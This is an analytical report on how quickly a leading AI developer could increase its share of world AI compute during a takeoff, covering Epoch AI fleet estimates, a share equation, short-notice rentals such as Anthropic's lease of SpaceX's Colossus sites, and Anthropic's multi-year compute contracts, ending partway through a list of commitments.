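# How fast a leading AI developer could enlarge its share of world compute during takeoff

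## What a developer's share of world compute is, and how it can change

AI compute is the processing power of the AI chips in the world's data centers. Companies that build AI models need it for research, including training new models, and for inference, which means running finished models for customers. The companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers. At the end of 2025, each used roughly a tenth of the world's AI compute or less.

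A takeoff, a period in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that capabilities rise far faster than before, could change that. Suppose one developer's automated research starts to produce results before everyone else's. The developer would want far more chips, to run more AI researchers and more of the experiments they propose. Rivals and governments would have little time to react if it could get those chips within months, but its early lead might fade before they arrived if getting them took years.

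A developer's compute share is the fraction of the world's operational AI compute that it uses. A share is dominant if it is more than half.

### Units, users and owners

AI chips differ too much in computing power for a simple count to be useful. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), a database from a research group that tracks computing trends, therefore measures fleets in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, which can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. The seventh generation of Google's AI chip, the TPU, can perform about 2.3 times as many, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e.

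A developer's compute share is the share of world compute it uses, whether or not it owns the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they run on and rent it from cloud companies instead. A developer could in principle reach a dominant share without owning any chips. By Epoch AI's count, five hyperscalers, or very large data-center owners (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), held 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Google owns more AI compute than any other company, but its lab Google DeepMind gets only part of it, because Google also rents chips to outsiders and runs its advertising systems on them.

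Cloud companies sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through their own services. The developer may be unable to switch the chips behind those services to research, so it is unclear whether they should count toward its share. Epoch AI counts them for Anthropic, which pays for them, but not for OpenAI, which does not. Including them would increase OpenAI's total by perhaps a quarter at most.

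A developer's share includes the compute it uses for both research and inference. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between the two in 2025, so it could have roughly doubled its research compute by cutting off its customers, without changing its share. A developer in a takeoff might well shift some of its compute this way, but it can move that compute only once, and it would lose revenue it uses to rent compute.

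### Who used how much at the end of 2025

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives compute estimates for the five developers that Epoch AI believes had the most in December 2025. They are the three already named, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and SpaceXAI, which was called xAI until SpaceX acquired it. The two right-hand columns of the table each divide Epoch AI's median estimates by a different possible figure for the world total.

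| Developer | Median, million H100e | 90% range | Share if 16 million were running | Share if 12 million were running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 10.9% | 14.5% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 9.9% | 13.2% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7.4% | 9.9% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6.2% | 8.3% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 3.8% | 5.1% |

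The world total is uncertain because nobody publishes a count of running chips. Epoch AI estimates the number of chips sold, mostly from the revenue that chip companies report. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts cumulative sales at about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Some of those chips were still in transit, in storage or waiting for installation. If chips take one quarter to go from sale to operation, the compute running at the end of December equaled everything sold by the end of September, about 16 million H100e. If they take two quarters, it was about 12 million.

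Evidence on the true delay is thin. CoreWeave, a company whose main business is renting out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took it about three months, and later in the year that it had cut this to weeks. But chip makers may book a sale to a server manufacturer well before any data center receives the machine. One quarter is a reasonable central guess, and the calculations below use 16 million. (The last column of the table somewhat overstates Google DeepMind and Meta, because a longer delay would also leave fewer of their own chips running.)

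The five estimates rest on evidence of very different quality, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes. OpenAI's estimate has the most direct evidence, because the company disclosed the electric power of the data centers it uses: about 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. How much compute that power supports depends on the chips. An H100 together with its share of the surrounding computer equipment draws about 1,450 watts. Nvidia's newer GB200 draws about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100e. A megawatt therefore supports about 690 H100e with the older chips and about 1,210 with the newer ones.

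Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's additions each year had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales, and runs the conversion many times with varied inputs. The range in the table covers the middle 90% of the results. For example, Epoch allows a one-in-ten chance that OpenAI's gigawatts include cooling and other building loads, which would make the fleet smaller. A separate calculation, from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion for 2025 and the rental prices of the time, gives 1.64 million H100e, which agrees well with the first method.

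Anthropic's figure is less certain. It starts from OpenAI's estimate, in a memo to its own investors, that Anthropic had 1.4 GW of capacity, and a rival's estimate in an investor memo calls for some suspicion. Anthropic also reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in 2025, although 1.4 GW is about three quarters of OpenAI's power. Growth late in the year and cheaper chips from Amazon and Google might explain the gap. A total above a million H100e is still plausible, because two Amazon campuses that probably serve mainly Anthropic together held an estimated 500,000 to 700,000, and Anthropic rented many chips elsewhere.

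For Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, Epoch AI estimates the parent company's running fleet and then, with a good deal of guesswork, the part that goes to the lab. Hence the wide ranges. SpaceXAI has the narrowest because most of its chips sat in two campuses near Memphis, Tennessee, whose size SpaceX has described in some detail. (The documentation gives its median as 635,000 H100e where the announcement has 615,000, a difference too small to matter here.)

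Epoch AI has no formal estimate for the end of 2026, but spending data suggest the direction of change. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that OpenAI's spending is growing about threefold a year. Spending only roughly tracks the number of chips because prices change, but both companies have probably increased their shares since the table's date, Anthropic more than OpenAI.

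### The share equation

A developer can raise its share by obtaining an outsized part of the new compute coming online or by taking over compute that others are already using. A short equation shows how much of each it needs.

Set the installed stock, meaning all the compute running on the starting date, equal to 1. The developer uses a fraction *s* of it. Over some period the world's stock grows by a factor *G*, so the additions, the new compute that comes online during the period, come to *G* − 1. The developer captures a fraction *f* of the additions. It also takes over existing chips from other users, whether by renting them, by buying the company that has them or by reassigning them within its own parent company. Call the amount *h*, as a fraction of the starting stock. At the end of the period the developer uses *s* + *f*(*G* − 1) + *h*, out of a world stock of *G*:

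**new share = (*s* + *f*(*G* − 1) + *h*) / *G***

Subtracting *s* from both sides gives the change in share, ((*f* − *s*)(*G* − 1) + *h*) / *G*. If the developer takes nothing from others, its share rises only when *f* is larger than *s*. A developer with 11% of the stock that obtains 11% of the additions still has an 11% share, even if its fleet triples in a year. The term *h* can also be negative, as when SpaceX began renting some of its capacity to other companies in 2026.

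This example starts from OpenAI's share at the end of 2025, *s* = 11%, and assumes that the world stock of compute triples every year, as Epoch AI estimates it did in 2025 because of rising chip output. The stock then grows by a factor of *G* = 3 over twelve months, √3 (about 1.73) over six months, and about 1.32 over three months.

If a developer starts with 11% of world compute, the world total triples in a year, and the developer captures half of the additions without taking any existing chips, its new share is (0.11 + 0.5 × 2) / 3, or 37%. To reach 50% in that year, it needs *f* = (1.5 − 0.11) / 2, or about 70% of all new AI compute in the world. Even if it got every new chip in the world for six months, its share would reach only (0.11 + 0.73) / 1.73, or about 49%.

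| Fraction of additions captured (*f*) | Share after 3 months | Share after 6 months | Share after 12 months | Existing chips also needed for half in 6 months (*h*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 14% | 17% | 20% | 57% |
| 50% | 20% | 27% | 37% | 39% |
| 70% | 25% | 36% | 50% | 24% |
| 100% | 32% | 49% | 70% | 2% |

The last column gives the existing chips the developer would have to take over to make up the difference. A developer that got half of the additions would also have to take over 39% of the chips running at the start to reach half of the world's compute in six months. With a starting stock of 16 million H100e, that is about 6.2 million H100e, which is three and a half times OpenAI's fleet and slightly more than the combined total used by the five developers in the table.

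That 39% is the same whether the deadline is six months, a year or five years. A developer that gets half of the new chips also needs half of the old ones to have half of the total, and this developer begins with 11%. Waiting helps only if the developer captures more than half of additions. If it captures less, the requirement rises with time, because the developer's gains are too small to keep up with the growth of the world stock. At 25% of additions, *h* rises from 57% for a six-month deadline to 89% for a twelve-month one, which is every chip that anyone else was using.

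### How far these numbers are from experience

We can use the same equation to estimate what fraction of the compute added in 2025 went to fast-growing developers. If the world stock tripled to 16 million H100e, it started the year at about 5.3 million, and about 10.7 million came online. OpenAI's fleet grew from roughly 0.39 million to 1.74 million, which is about 13% of the additions. Anthropic's grew from 0.21 million to 1.19 million, or about 9%. All five developers together went from about 1.5 million to 6.1 million, or about 44%. These fractions are as uncertain as the estimates behind them, but they are all far below 70%. To reach that level, a single developer would need more than five times OpenAI's 2025 fraction, and about one and a half times what the five obtained together.

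To reach half of world compute in a year, the developer would have to grow its fleet about fourteenfold, from 1.74 million H100e to 24 million, while the world stock tripled from 16 million to 48 million. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in each of 2024 and 2025. If a developer's compute quadrupled each year while the world's tripled, its share would grow by only a third each year, and would take a little over five years to rise from 11% to half.

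The uncertainty about OpenAI's starting share has little effect on the fraction of new compute it would need. OpenAI had 8% of world compute if its fleet was at the low end of its estimated range and 16 million H100e were running worldwide, or 18% if its fleet was at the high end and 12 million were running. To reach half of world compute in a year, it would need 71% of additions in the first case and 66% in the second. These are close because world compute triples over the year, so the starting fleet's share falls to a third of what it was. An error of several points in the December 2025 estimates, or a gain of a few points during 2026, would therefore change the main result only slightly.

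Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* puts growth of the world stock at 3.3 times a year since 2022, slightly faster than the tripling in the example. More recent figures are lower. Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* puts the growth of compute capacity at 2.6 times. According to Epoch AI, the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, after a surge of roughly six times in 2023. If additions keep growing at about 2.5 times a year, the growth of the whole stock will settle toward the same rate.

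A developer has a harder time raising its share quickly when world compute grows more slowly, because there are fewer new chips to capture relative to existing ones. If world compute grows by a factor of 2.6 a year, the developer needs 74% of the additions to reach half of the total in twelve months, and taking all of the additions for six months brings it to 45%. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, assumed a factor of 2.25, which raises the twelve-month requirement to 81%. Assuming that compute triples each year is somewhat generous for a takeoff that starts in 2027, unless the takeoff itself speeds up chip production.

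### What the equation leaves out

The equation has no term for chips that wear out or are scrapped. The omission is minor while the stock triples every year, because two thirds of the world's compute is then less than a year old and eight ninths is less than two years old. Epoch AI makes the same simplification in *AI Chip Sales*, the source of the world total, and judges the effect on the stock to be small.

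Treating every H100e as equally useful is a more serious simplification. The unit reflects theoretical peak arithmetic speed, but real performance also depends on memory and on how fast chips exchange data. In Li's comparison, compute capacity grew 2.6 times while capacity for agentic inference, which means running AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6 times. Automated AI research consists largely of agentic inference.

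New chips are thus worth more to a developer in a takeoff than their H100e rating suggests, and old ones less. This helps a developer with first access to the newest chips and weakens the case for acquiring other people's old ones. Suppose that the world stock of agentic inference capacity grows 4.6 times a year and that the developer starts with 11% of it. Capturing all additions for six months would then raise its share to 59% instead of 49%, and capturing half of them for a year would raise it to 42% instead of 37%. Reaching half of the world stock in a year would still require about 61% of additions.

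The equation also treats *f* and *h* as free choices, up to the point where the developer has everything, but in practice other people own the chips. Hyperscalers own 71% of the stock, so even if every other owner handed over all its chips, the developer would gain at most 29% of the total, short of the 39% in the example. At least some of the remainder of that 39% would have to come from Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft or Oracle, which all need chips for their own AI work, for cloud customers under contract, or both. An American developer could also hardly count on getting the compute in China, where about 10% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 has ended up, according to the customs-based estimates in Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

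Finally, the calculations measure time from the moment *f* reaches its new level. A real developer also faces a lead time between deciding to obtain compute and having it run. If it keeps receiving 11% of additions for six months after the decision and then gets every new chip, it has 49% of world compute after twelve months, compared with 70% if there were no wait. A long lead time can therefore rule out a fast rise even for a developer with unlimited money. Whether a developer needs months or years to reach a dominant share depends on how large *f* and *h* can get and how soon after the decision the first of the additional chips can be running.

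## Renting at short notice: the spot market and Anthropic's lease of Colossus

A developer that wants more compute within weeks has to get chips that are already running. It can rent them in small lots on the open market or lease a whole data center from one owner. In both cases, the chips count toward *h*, the term in the share equation for compute taken over from other users. The open market probably has too few chips available to raise a leader's share by more than a few percentage points. The best-documented lease of a whole site is Anthropic's 2026 deal for SpaceX's Colossus 1. Together with part of a second site, it added between one and two percentage points to Anthropic's share in about two months.

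### Renting by the hour

Cloud companies rent out GPUs, the type of AI chip that Nvidia makes, at a price per chip-hour. In spot rental, the customer pays the going price and makes no long commitment. At the cheapest tier, the provider can take the machine back at short notice, which at Amazon is two minutes. A customer that needs many chips for a fixed period can book them ahead, but such bookings are small by a frontier developer's standards. When Amazon introduced its Capacity Blocks in 2023, one booking covered at most 512 GPUs, in 64 servers, for up to 14 days. Matching the 220,000 GPUs of Colossus 1 would take about 430 blocks of that size.

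For training, many small lots are a poor substitute for one large site. A large training run spreads one calculation over tens of thousands of chips, which constantly exchange results and wait for the slowest one. Even a short distance between sites can cause problems. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX ran into delays when it tried to link Colossus 1 to two other campuses more than 10 miles away. The site's aging network and mix of chip generations contributed to the delays.

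Inference depends less on having all the chips in one place, because one copy of a large model typically fits on a server or a rack of servers, and separate copies can work without exchanging much data. A leader could therefore run many of its AI researchers on scattered chips and keep its large clusters for the experiments that need them. It would need software that can spread work over many kinds of hardware. Anthropic already has such software. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, describes a system, developed over years, that assigns the company's work to Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips at different cloud providers.

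Security is harder to fix with software. To run a model on rented chips, a developer has to copy the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, onto the provider's machines. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model. Renting from fifty small providers would expose the weights to the staff and security systems of all fifty. A developer whose lead depended on an unreleased model would have a lot to lose from a theft, so it would probably turn down the least secure providers, however little they charged.

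### How much is for rent, and at what price

There seems to be no published estimate of how much of the world's compute a customer could rent at short notice. In November 2026, some providers cut off their Chinese customers after a new US rule restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in data centers abroad. The head of the neocloud General Compute guessed that about 1 GW might return to the market (Сизов, 2026, *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article), which gives a rough idea of what the market can absorb. Depending on the chips, 1 GW is 0.7 to 1.2 million H100e, or 1.5% to 3% of all the compute running in late November if the world stock tripled during 2026.

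Rental prices barely reacted to the rule, evidently because other customers wanted the chips. Ornn, which publishes a rental price index, saw a slight one-time dip in on-demand prices when the rule came in. Its competitor Silicon Data saw no effect on demand.

GPU rental prices had been rising all year. Epoch AI put the increase at about 30% by May 2026 and named Anthropic and OpenAI as the most likely cause. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put the rise from February to August at over 40%. By Ornn's index, the price of an hour on a B200, a chip from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, rose 40% from early September to early December, from $6.38 to $8.92. The research firm SemiAnalysis recorded a 20% rise over the same three months, from $5.52 to $6.62.

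The two indexes differ by more than $2 for the same chip at the same time, so neither is precise. For the older H100, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares an index of actual rentals in mid-October, at $2.74, with a median advertised price of $3.53 from 36 listings. In a market this thin and opaque, a buyer that wanted hundreds of thousands of chips would push the price up long before it had them all.

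Still, few chips can be standing idle if the rent for a given chip rises by 20% to 40% in three months, because rent normally falls as faster chips come out. Higher prices for AI services do not explain the increase. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that as GPU rents rose in 2026, the price of tokens, the units of text in which developers bill for their models, fell. The rise in rents therefore probably reflects a growing volume of use.

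So there was little spare capacity at the end of 2026. A leader with enough money could still outbid other customers, but it would have to wait for their contracts to end, except in the small part of the market that rents by the hour.

### Anthropic takes over Colossus 1

SpaceX's AI division built Colossus 1 in a former Electrolux building in Memphis in 2024, and the site was already running at full size when Anthropic leased it. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, published on May 6, 2026, announced that the company would use "within the month" all of the site's capacity of more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 GPUs. The two companies had signed the deal three days earlier.

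Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, an entry in its directory of data centers, puts the site at 276,000 H100e. It had about 150,000 H100s, 50,000 of the similar H200, and 30,000 B200s. (Epoch AI's earlier figure of about 300,000 H100e was a rounder number for the same site.)

The lease soon expanded to the neighboring Colossus 2. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* quotes Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, on plans to add newer chips there throughout June. By June 12, when SpaceX published the final prospectus for its stock market listing, the lease covered about 325,000 GPUs across the two sites.

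Under the original terms in SpaceX's May filing, Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June while capacity ramped up (reproduced in Willison 2026). Either side could end the agreements on 90 days' notice. The full term would cost Anthropic about $45 billion. Spread over 325,000 GPUs, the monthly fee comes to $5.27 per GPU-hour.

The firm commitment was much shorter than three years. The fullest account of the terms is *Anthropic and SpaceX*, by the financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026). According to the June prospectus, either side could give 90 days' notice after the first three months. The firm commitment was therefore about half a year, and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, described the deal on May 28 as a 180-day lease.

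It is harder to establish whether the chips arrived on time. Epoch AI assumes that Anthropic was using Colossus 1 by June 1, but only because Anthropic had announced that it would be. Anthropic raised its customers' usage limits on the day of the announcement, but this is weak evidence that the chips had arrived, because Anthropic also credited other new supply. The payments are stronger evidence. Cape Fear Advisors calculate that SpaceX's largest customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, paid it about $5.03 billion in the third quarter, or $1.68 billion a month. That is above the full June rate, so the original capacity had very probably arrived by the summer, and more was on its way. A delay of a few weeks in May or June is possible.

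### What the lease added to Anthropic's share

If world compute tripled during 2026 from 16 million H100e, about 25.3 million H100e were running at the end of May, and Colossus 1 was 1.1% of that. The lease's other 100,000 or so GPUs, at Colossus 2, were a newer kind equal to about 2.5 H100e each, so they added roughly 250,000 H100e. At the end of June, the whole lease was about 530,000 H100e out of 27.7 million, or 1.9%. If chips start running two quarters after they are sold, the world total was smaller and the lease was about 2.5% of it.

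The leased compute equaled 44% of Anthropic's estimated fleet at the end of 2025, and the lease took about two months. SpaceX gave up close to half of its end-of-2025 compute by leasing out Colossus 1 alone.

A lease of a fixed number of chips becomes a smaller share of world compute as the world stock grows. By the end of 2026, with 48 million H100e running, the original 530,000 H100e would be 1.1% of the total. Anthropic has been adding to its lease. It disclosed in its listing prospectus of October 26 that it had amended the agreements and would pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once all capacity arrived, which it expected in December. Its spending could reach $120.5 billion sometime in 2029.

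Anthropic did not disclose how many chips the larger fee buys. If the extra $1.85 billion a month pays for new chips at the price Google pays SpaceX, about $11.50 per GPU-hour, it covers about 220,000 GPUs, or 560,000 H100e. The lease would then total about 1.1 million H100e, a little over 2% of world compute at the end of the year. If part of the increase is higher rent on the old chips, the total is lower. Either way, the 2.5-fold increase in the fee would raise the lease's share of world compute only slightly, if at all, above its June level.

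### Google's lease

Google became SpaceX's next big tenant, agreeing to pay $920 million a month for about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs from October 2026 to June 2029, according to Reuters' *SpaceX lands Google AI compute deal after Anthropic pact ahead of IPO* (2026). Capacity ramps up through September at a reduced fee. In The Decoder's *SpaceX signs $920 million per month deal with Google*, a Google Cloud spokesperson called the deal "bridge capacity" for a platform on which business customers run AI agents.

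| | Anthropic, June terms | Anthropic, October terms | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly fee at full delivery | $1.25 billion | about $3.1 billion | $920 million |
| GPUs | about 325,000 | undisclosed | about 110,000 |
| Fee per GPU-hour | $5.27 | unknown | $11.46 |
| Full delivery due | end of June 2026 | December 2026 | end of September 2026 |
| First possible notice | about August 2026 | January and March 2027 | end of December 2026 |
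| Notice period | 90 days | 90 days | 90 days |

Google's rate of $11.46 an hour was about twice the index price of a B200 in early September ($5.52 to $6.38), but it also covers ordinary processors, memory and other components. Anthropic's lower average partly reflects the many older chips in Colossus 1. Still, Google was evidently willing to pay a great deal to get so many chips in one place on a fixed date.

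Google also had a longer lead time, close to four months compared with about one month for the chips already running in Colossus 1. Cape Fear Advisors argue in *SpaceX, Adding It Up* that SpaceX had not yet built the capacity when it signed in June, since an owner with 110,000 idle GPUs would have charged the full fee at once. They estimate that SpaceX gave up about $2.76 billion in fees by waiting until October. If the chips were not there by September 30, Google could end the contract after a one-month grace period or take fewer chips for less money.

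If the GPUs Google rented are all Blackwells, they equal about 280,000 H100e, or 0.8% of the world's compute at the end of September. Google rented them for its cloud customers, so they may have added little to Google DeepMind's share.

### Why a rival gave up its chips

SpaceX develops its own model, Grok, and competes with both tenants, but it had technical reasons to lease out Colossus 1. The difficulties that Constantin describes made the site awkward for training Grok, while the newer facilities have uniform Blackwell chips. SpaceX was already training its next model at Colossus 2. Anthropic wanted Colossus 1 mainly for inference, to serve its subscribers, so these difficulties probably mattered less to it.

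SpaceX also wanted revenue before its stock market listing in June, and described the lease to investors as a way to "monetize unused compute capacity". By November, renting compute to Anthropic and Google brought in more than half of SpaceX's revenue, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026). Musk sidelined some of the company's own AI projects and warned that renting out chips might be more profitable than developing new AI.

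A leader looking for more compute in a takeoff would want owners like this one, with large modern sites and AI models that earn less than the rent. There cannot be many, because the world's entire stock of compute at the end of 2025 equaled about 58 sites the size of Colossus 1, and the five hyperscalers owned the equivalent of 41 of them. The number of large sites still available to the leader must be smaller than the remaining 17, because some of that compute is in minor data centers, some is in China, and some is already rented by frontier developers.

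To reach a dominant share, the developer in the previous section's example would need 22 sites the size of Colossus 1 in addition to half of all newly added compute. Even SpaceX's whole AI fleet would fall well short of that. If Colossus 2 reached the 1.4 million H100e that SpaceX was aiming for in 2026, the two sites together would hold about 1.7 million, or 3.5% of the world total at the end of that year.

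Owners might also become less willing to rent out their chips during a takeoff. SpaceX leased Colossus 1 to Anthropic when the rent was worth more to it than using the chips itself. If early results showed that automated research works, every owner with a competent AI team would have a reason to keep its chips. An owner whose team was too far behind to use them well might still prefer the rent, especially if the leader offered several times the usual price.

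### A landlord that can end the lease

Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* quotes Musk on why SpaceX asked for the short term: "I thought we might need the compute back at some point". Under the 90-day clause, SpaceX could take the compute back in the middle of a takeoff that lasted six months or a year. A leader with 11% of world compute would fall to 9% if it lost a lease on 2%, and in a tight market it might not find a replacement within the notice period.

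Evicting a tenant might not cost SpaceX much. When the US securities regulator questioned it about the Anthropic agreements, SpaceX replied that it could easily find other customers for the capacity, given the shortage, or use the chips for its own models. It would also have some warning that a tenant was pulling ahead, because a landlord can see how heavily its machines are used and how urgently the tenant asks for more. Anthropic warns investors that its main cloud suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, could similarly put their own needs first, and that what they learn about its compute plans could help them compete with it.

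SpaceX has a financial reason to keep renting out the chips, however. Anthropic probably accounted for 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter. Another tenant might pay as much, but SpaceX would lose that income if it kept the chips for itself. A landlord in this position seems more likely to use the notice period to demand a higher rent than to take the chips back for its own use. Musk has said the deal might end, or the companies might renew it at a lower, equal or higher price.

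A tenant can also negotiate a longer guaranteed term before its landlord becomes alarmed. Under the June terms, SpaceX could have taken Colossus back by early November 2026. Under the amended terms, SpaceX cannot give notice until January 2027 on one agreement and March 2027 on the other, so Anthropic is sure of the capacity under the first until early April and under the second until the end of May. That covers a takeoff of a few months if it starts soon after the signing, but not one that starts a year later.

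Anthropic may itself want to leave. Parekh (2026), in the industry newsletter *AI*, wrote on November 30 that Anthropic was handing chips back and that SpaceX had cut its rent for Blackwell chips from $15.50, presumably per hour, to about $11. The contract allowed no notice before January, so an earlier return would have needed SpaceX's consent. The reduced rent was still well above Ornn's $8.92 for a B200. Musk said in the same week that Google wanted more capacity, according to Kowalski (2026) in *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*. These reports suggest that SpaceX had been charging more than the market would bear, and they are weak evidence of a glut.

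Anthropic has come to depend on expensive short-term compute, so it has good reason to look for cheaper supply. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), $5.0 billion of the company's $9.9 billion in third-quarter compute and infrastructure costs went to compute under short-term commitments, "which currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts. Compute costs rose from 48 to 58 cents per dollar of revenue in one quarter, and Anthropic named the short-term compute as a main cause of its $567 million operating loss.

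Renting also let Anthropic expand quickly that quarter, with much of its growth coming from chips it had arranged to rent at short notice. It spent $5.0 billion on short-term supply, while its total compute costs rose by $4.3 billion from the second quarter, though some of that supply had already begun in May and June. Anthropic plans to replace the rented chips with cheaper long-term capacity as it becomes available. But most of the capacity that still depends on its partners' financing, buildings or permits is due only after September 2027, and SpaceX can end both agreements months before then.

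## Multi-year leases: Anthropic's contracts from October 2025 to November 2026

The cheaper capacity that Anthropic is waiting for comes mostly under multi-year leases. By November 2026 the company owed about $900 billion under leases and purchase contracts, most of which it had signed that year. A new lease typically delivers its first compute 12 to 18 months after signing, so it helps in a short takeoff only if the developer signed it well beforehand. Even Anthropic's contracts will probably give it only 11% to 17% of the compute that the world adds in 2026 and 2027, far below the roughly 70% a developer would need to reach a dominant share within a year.

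### How a multi-year lease works

The customer reserves a fixed amount of capacity, often before the provider has built it. The provider hands over the capacity in blocks (tranches) on an agreed schedule (a ramp), and the customer starts paying for each block once that block is ready to use. Anthropic's contract with Nscale, for example, covers 460 megawatts over six years for $45 billion, or about $16 million per megawatt per year. Peterson's analyst note *Anthropic* (2026) gives the same rate for Anthropic's deal with Lambda, another chip-rental company.

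Most such leases are take-or-pay contracts, under which the customer pays for the reserved capacity even if it doesn't use it. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) describes the terms of Anthropic's largest cloud contracts. If Anthropic spends less than the agreed minimum at Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference. It can cancel the Amazon contract only if Amazon seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach. At Microsoft, it can also cancel any tranche that Microsoft has not delivered.

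Take-or-pay terms help landlords borrow. A gigawatt of AI data center capacity costs more than $50 billion including chips, which few landlords can fund themselves. Lenders will provide much of it if a tenant has promised to pay rent for years, regardless of how its business goes. Anthropic relies heavily on this arrangement. It spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026).

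Other companies put up the money for data centres and chips that Anthropic leases. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them*, reports that the Australian investment group Macquarie and Singapore's state fund GIC will finance and own new US sites and rent them to Anthropic. Lenders sometimes want more security than Anthropic's promise to pay. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a company that buys Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic has about $35 billion of debt, of which the chip designer Broadcom guarantees $29 billion.

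Some of the power and data-center contracts run for 20 years, because a company that builds a gas plant for one customer needs that customer for decades. Anthropic also bears uncapped fuel costs at some planned sites. A leader in a takeoff could use similar long-term contracts to order far more compute than it could afford to buy, but the landlord would still need time to build.

### What Anthropic signed, and how soon it gets the chips

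The table lists five of Anthropic's main contracts. The payments to the three cloud companies are the minimums in its November filing.

| Supplier | Signed | Size | Payment and term | First new capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | October 2025 and March 2026 | over 1 GW in 2026, more later | at least $121.3 billion, April 2026 to July 2033 | 2026 |
| Fluidstack | November 2025 | sites in Texas and New York | $50 billion | 2026 |
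| Microsoft | November 2025 | up to 1 GW | at least $44.9 billion, November 2026 to June 2033 | November 2026 |
| Amazon | April 2026 | up to 5 GW | at least $110 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 | about 1 GW by the end of 2026 |
| TeraWulf | by July 2026 | 0.4 GW in Kentucky | 20 years | 2027 |

Microsoft's contract began a year after the signing. The former bitcoin miner Hut 8 announced its lease at a campus in Louisiana in December 2025, and Parekh reports that the first compute there is due in the second quarter of 2027, 16 to 18 months later. Both delays fit the usual gap of 12 to 18 months between ordering compute and having it, a figure Global Data Center Hub takes from Anthropic's filing.

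Amazon promised its first gigawatt within nine months of signing, probably because much of the construction was already under way. Fluidstack, which builds and runs data centers for AI companies, was also quick. Anthropic (2025) announced in November 2025 that the Texas and New York sites would open during 2026, and its first dedicated data center started running that year. A leader might therefore get some compute in less than a year from a provider with half-finished sites, if nobody else had reserved them.

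By the summer of 2026, Anthropic was signing with much smaller and newer companies. In August it signed a $9 billion deal with Riot Platforms, another bitcoin miner, and a $10 billion deal with Volta Infra, a seven-month-old startup. Hsiao (2026), in *Anthropic's scramble for compute is reshaping how AI labs finance their chips*, interprets the Volta deal as a hedge against depending on a few suppliers. It also suggests that the large providers had little left to offer for the next year or two. In July, Anthropic had agreed to buy up to 2 GW of GPU capacity from Nvidia's competitor AMD, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026).

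The gigawatts in these announcements are mostly upper limits, while the dollar amounts are often minimums. The minimum in Amazon's contract, for example, comes to $11 billion a year. Long-term rents range from about $10 million per megawatt per year, implied by Parekh's figures for the Louisiana campus, to the $16 million that Nscale charges. At those rates, $11 billion pays for 0.7 to 1.1 GW of the 5 GW announced. Amazon's own chips may be cheaper, but Anthropic would still have to spend several times the minimum to use all 5 GW.

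### Why the published totals differ

In the autumn of 2026, published totals for Anthropic's commitments ranged from $517 billion to $900.9 billion. The totals differ partly because Anthropic kept signing contracts and partly because they count different things.

The lowest figure, for 14.8 GW of capacity, comes from The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*, published in September. Later that month Reuters obtained a draft of Anthropic's stock market prospectus and arrived at nearly the same total, $518 billion. Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*, gives the breakdown:

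- Broadcom: $161.2 billion of equipment leases
- Google: $111.1 billion
- Amazon: $110 billion
- SpaceX: up to $84.5 billion
- Microsoft: $31.4 billion
- AMD: just over $20 billion

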